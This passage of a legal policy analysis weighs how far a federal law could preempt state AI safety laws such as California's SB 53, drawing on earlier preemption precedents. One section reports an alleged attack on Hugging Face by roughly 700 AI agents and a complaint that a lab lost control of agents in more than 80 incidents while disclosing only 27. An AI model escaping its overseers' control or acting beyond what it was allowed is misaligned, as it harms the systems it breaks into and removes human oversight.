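But few states taxed internet access in 1998. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* counts nearly 100 AI measures in 38 states, many with their own supporters. In a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Alvarez (2025) attacked the moratorium as overreaching. With Democrats in control of both chambers from January, even the 2 percent forecast depends on the ban passing with little notice as part of a large bill.

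### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Drug tracking is the closest precedent for a federal ceiling on AI safety. California passed the stricter law first, companies asked for one national system, and Congress adopted much of California's approach while ending the state's power to enforce it. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act followed a similar pattern. Its duties for the most advanced models closely track the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

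But drug distributors were united, and a deadly outbreak had pressured Congress to pass a drug safety bill. The June draft of the AI bill drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) expects that overriding state AI laws will require a bipartisan deal. Jung works for TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology.

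That deal would probably combine federal duties, which Democrats want, with preemption, which Republicans want. Senate negotiators were working on such a combination in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, so a ceiling has only about a 20 percent chance of passing. If it did pass, courts would very probably enforce it on the subjects it named.

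A federal floor could follow the consumer finance provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, which preserve state laws that protect consumers better than federal law does. Democrats held the White House and both chambers when they passed that act. In 2027 they will need Republican votes and a Republican president's signature, and a floor would give the companies little relief from state laws. The new House is more likely to start with a floor, but a ceiling is more likely to become law.

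The June draft's sponsors instead compared it to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the Clean Air Act, because state and federal officials enforce both laws (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). But shared enforcement does not determine what rules states can set. The privacy act bars inconsistent state requirements, while the Clean Air Act lets states set stricter limits for factories.

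### Fitting AI into an existing federal regime

To copy Kalshi, an AI developer would need an old statute with a broad definition and a strong jurisdiction clause. One candidate is export control law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used it on June 12 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

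A developer could argue that the federal government now controls the release of powerful models through export law, and that states must therefore stay out. But export law governs who may receive a technology, and it has no clause like the one giving the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures exchanges. A company can also obey an export order and still report an incident to California.

A developer could instead call its model an information service, as Charter did with its phone service. But Charter won in the Eighth Circuit, which does not include California, New York or Illinois.

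### How section 9(b) compares with the mobile phone law

The 1993 mobile phone law is a useful guide to section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act because both list the state powers they remove. The 1993 law ended state control of rates and market entry, and section 9(b) would end state control of catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

The U.S. House text applies the ban to obligations "with respect to" those areas. In 2013 the Supreme Court unanimously read the same words narrowly in a law that preempts state regulation of trucking. It let a New Hampshire man sue a company that had towed and disposed of his car, because the suit was not about transporting property, the subject Congress had named. A court would probably read section 9(b) similarly and limit it to the three areas.

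The table applies that reading to SB 53.

| What SB 53 requires or creates | Area in section 9 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | Risk disclosure | Ends |
| Publishing risk assessments for new models | Risk disclosure | Ends |
| Sending the state summaries of risks from internal use | Risk disclosure | Ends |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Incident reporting | Ends |
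| Not making false statements about catastrophic risk | Probably risk disclosure | Probably ends, though general fraud law survives |
| Following the published safety plan | None clearly | Uncertain |
| Protecting employees who report dangers | None | Survives |
| Planning a public computing cluster | None | Survives |

The duty to follow a safety plan is the hardest to classify as preempted or not. Section 9 covers the disclosure of a company's safety practices and outsiders' assessments of them, but it does not mention state laws that require a company to follow its plan. The federal bill would also require large developers to publish a plan, so California could try to enforce that plan under its own law. It could argue that this duty is not a "new" obligation banned by section 9(b), because the federal bill already imposes it. Courts have let states copy federal duties under similar clauses.

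A developer would answer that Congress itself chose the enforcers and penalties, and that Representative Lori Trahan's office named SB 53 as a target. The developer would probably win. Congress could settle the matter by adding "compliance with safety plans" to the list.

The employee protections would matter more if section 9(b) passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* criticizes the federal bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. SB 53 would still protect employees in California, but those in states without such protections would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

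### General laws and state contracts

Section 9(c) leaves in place general laws that do not target AI developers, and California is already using such laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

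California's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. SB 53 would have been a poor basis for the suit because it counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

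Section 9(c) would probably protect the claim for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. A court order requiring OpenAI to report every future loss of control to the state would be more vulnerable, because Section 9(b) also covers a state "order, or other requirement," and an order written for one AI company looks much less general than the law behind it. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the medical device cases, when it treated a jury's verdict under ordinary injury law as a state requirement.

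California could also reimpose some of SB 53's duties through its own contracts. Section 9(c) lets states set rules for the AI systems they buy, so the state could refuse to buy from any developer that does not send it incident reports. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. The explicit savings clause in Section 9(c) would give California a stronger defense than Wisconsin had.

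The FCC's failed attempt to treat rules about mobile phone bills as rules about rates suggests that developers would try to bring other state laws within "catastrophic risk disclosure," such as California's requirement that companies publish summaries of their training data. They would probably lose, because section 9 covers information about training only when the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk.

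### Other lawyers' precedents

Bullock uses precedents from laws on meat inspection, vehicle emissions, trucking and commercial email to make a more worrying forecast about the June draft. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating" AI development, a phrase that no existing preemption statute uses. Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did when it rejected California's slaughterhouse rules. Under that test, the draft would have preempted California's training-data law, Colorado's rewritten AI law, and part of a Texas law against AI systems built to produce child sexual abuse material.

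Bullock would accept what the article calls "one-to-one preemption," which overrides state rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports only in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects. Section 9(b), published later in July, comes much closer to that, but it also covers developers that have no federal duties, and it has no end date. Bullock's main objection to the June draft, that it would block stronger state laws as AI becomes more dangerous, therefore applies even more strongly to section 9(b).

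*Beware the AI Preemption Trap* makes a strong criticism of the White House's March 2026 framework by comparing it with constitutional law instead of preemption statutes. The framework would preempt state AI laws that impose an "undue burden," a phrase from the dormant Commerce Clause cases, but its test covers only the burden on AI and leaves out a law's local benefits. A state law that survived a constitutional challenge could therefore still be preempted.

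The article is less convincing when it argues that saving "generally applicable" laws has no precedent in preemption statutes. The 2000 derivatives act preserved "antifraud provisions of general applicability," and the federal law on employee benefits saves generally applicable criminal laws. The article's warning still matters, because companies can tell legislators that existing law covers AI and then argue in court that it does not. AI companies sued over chatbots and suicide have argued that a chatbot is not a product and that they owe its users no duty of care.

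Supporters of preemption draw a different lesson from history. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute piece about a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues that experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork of state laws to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, makes a similar case for uniform standards.

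The internet tax ban partly supports Londono's argument, since thousands of local governments could have taxed the same service. Broadband supports it less, since companies have operated under different state net neutrality laws for years and the clearest reported harm is that AT&T withdrew a few offers. The burden of a patchwork depends on how much the state rules differ, and the three AI safety laws differ little so far.

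### Where AI differs from the earlier industries

No federal agency approves AI models before companies release them. This weakens the case for preemption in court, since the makers of medical devices and pesticides won by pointing to a federal decision about a particular product. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private organizations would assess the largest developers' safeguards, but a court would probably give a private assessment less weight than an FDA approval.

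The lack of an agency is also a good reason for Congress to act. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock warns that auditors could compete to be the least demanding. The state has little capacity to police them, while a federal office with the power to license auditors and revoke their licenses could police them better. States would then get something valuable in return for giving up their own audit rules.

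The state laws also cover very few companies. That should make lobbying easier to organize, but it weakens the argument that fifty sets of rules would overwhelm small businesses. The companies with the heaviest duties under SB 53 can afford to file several similar reports. Drug distributors also had the support of pharmacies in every congressional district, while the leading AI developers are concentrated in California.

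Disagreement among the companies also makes a federal ceiling less likely. Casino owners split over online poker and never got their federal license. Drug distributors, who made preemption their top priority, won it. AI developers look more like the casino owners, since OpenAI and Anthropic took opposing positions on state AI laws in 2025.

The worst harms that the safety laws address have not happened, so no victims or injury lawyers are lobbying on either side. For now this favors deadlock, which leaves the state laws in place. A disaster would probably lead Congress to pass a law quickly, and that law could still displace state rules, as the laws passed after the Dalkon Shield injuries and the 2008 financial crisis did. A serious AI accident would therefore raise the chance of a federal ceiling well above 20 percent and make a bare moratorium almost impossible.

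AI models also change faster than agencies can write rules. The FDA proposed its licensing standards for drug wholesalers more than six years late, but the business had changed little in that time. A similar delay would do much more harm in AI, because a standard could be out of date before it took effect. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules and requires yearly reviews of the standards for safety plans. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that private assessors can adapt faster than a federal regulator.

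Those features would help, but a ceiling is still riskier for AI than it was for drug tracking because AI changes faster. If developers found a dangerous capability that the federal rules did not cover, states could not require them to disclose their tests for it until Congress or the Commerce Department acted. The June draft would at least have ended its ban on state laws after three years. Restoring that limit would force Congress to revisit the question.
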